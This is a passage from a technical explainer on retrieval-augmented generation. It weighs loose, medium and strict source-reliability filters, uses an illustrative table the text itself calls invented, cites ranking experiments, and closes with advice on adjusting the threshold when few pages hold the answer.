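A strict training filter loses some good pairs, but others usually teach the same thing. In retrieval, a strict filter may remove the one page that holds the answer. Suppose a search returns one true page and one false page for each question. The model answers correctly 90% of the time if it sees only the true page, 50% if it sees both and 5% if it sees only the false one. If it sees neither, it says that it doesn't know. These invented figures show what three filters would do, assuming that each decides about the two pages independently:

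| Filter | Keeps the true page | Keeps the false page | Correct | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 60% | 63% | 2% | 35% |
| Medium | 85% | 25% | 68% | 11% | 21% |
| Strict | 45% | 5% | 40% | 52% | 8% |

The medium filter gives the most correct answers, but the strict filter is better if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is plausible for questions about medicines but not for questions about old films.

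Experiments on ranking also support balancing reliability with relevance. With the smaller Llama model and the same documents in every source, dRAG scored 42.7% when it weighted the two equally, but about 34% when it ranked by reliability alone. Li and Chen got their best answers with a weight of 0.6 on trust, and results were stable between 0.5 and 0.8. In a test with 1,000 simulated sources, Hwang and colleagues' system was right 68.9% of the time when it used the four most reliable sources, and 76.8% when it used the four most reliable sources that had relevant information.

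The right strictness also depends on how many independent pages hold the answer. If ten do, the strict filter in the table would lose all of them only about once in 400 questions. If only the village museum describes the old mill, the filter would lose the answer more than half the time. A system can start with a strict threshold and lower it only when nothing relevant passes. It can then tell the user that the answer rests on a single unrated source.
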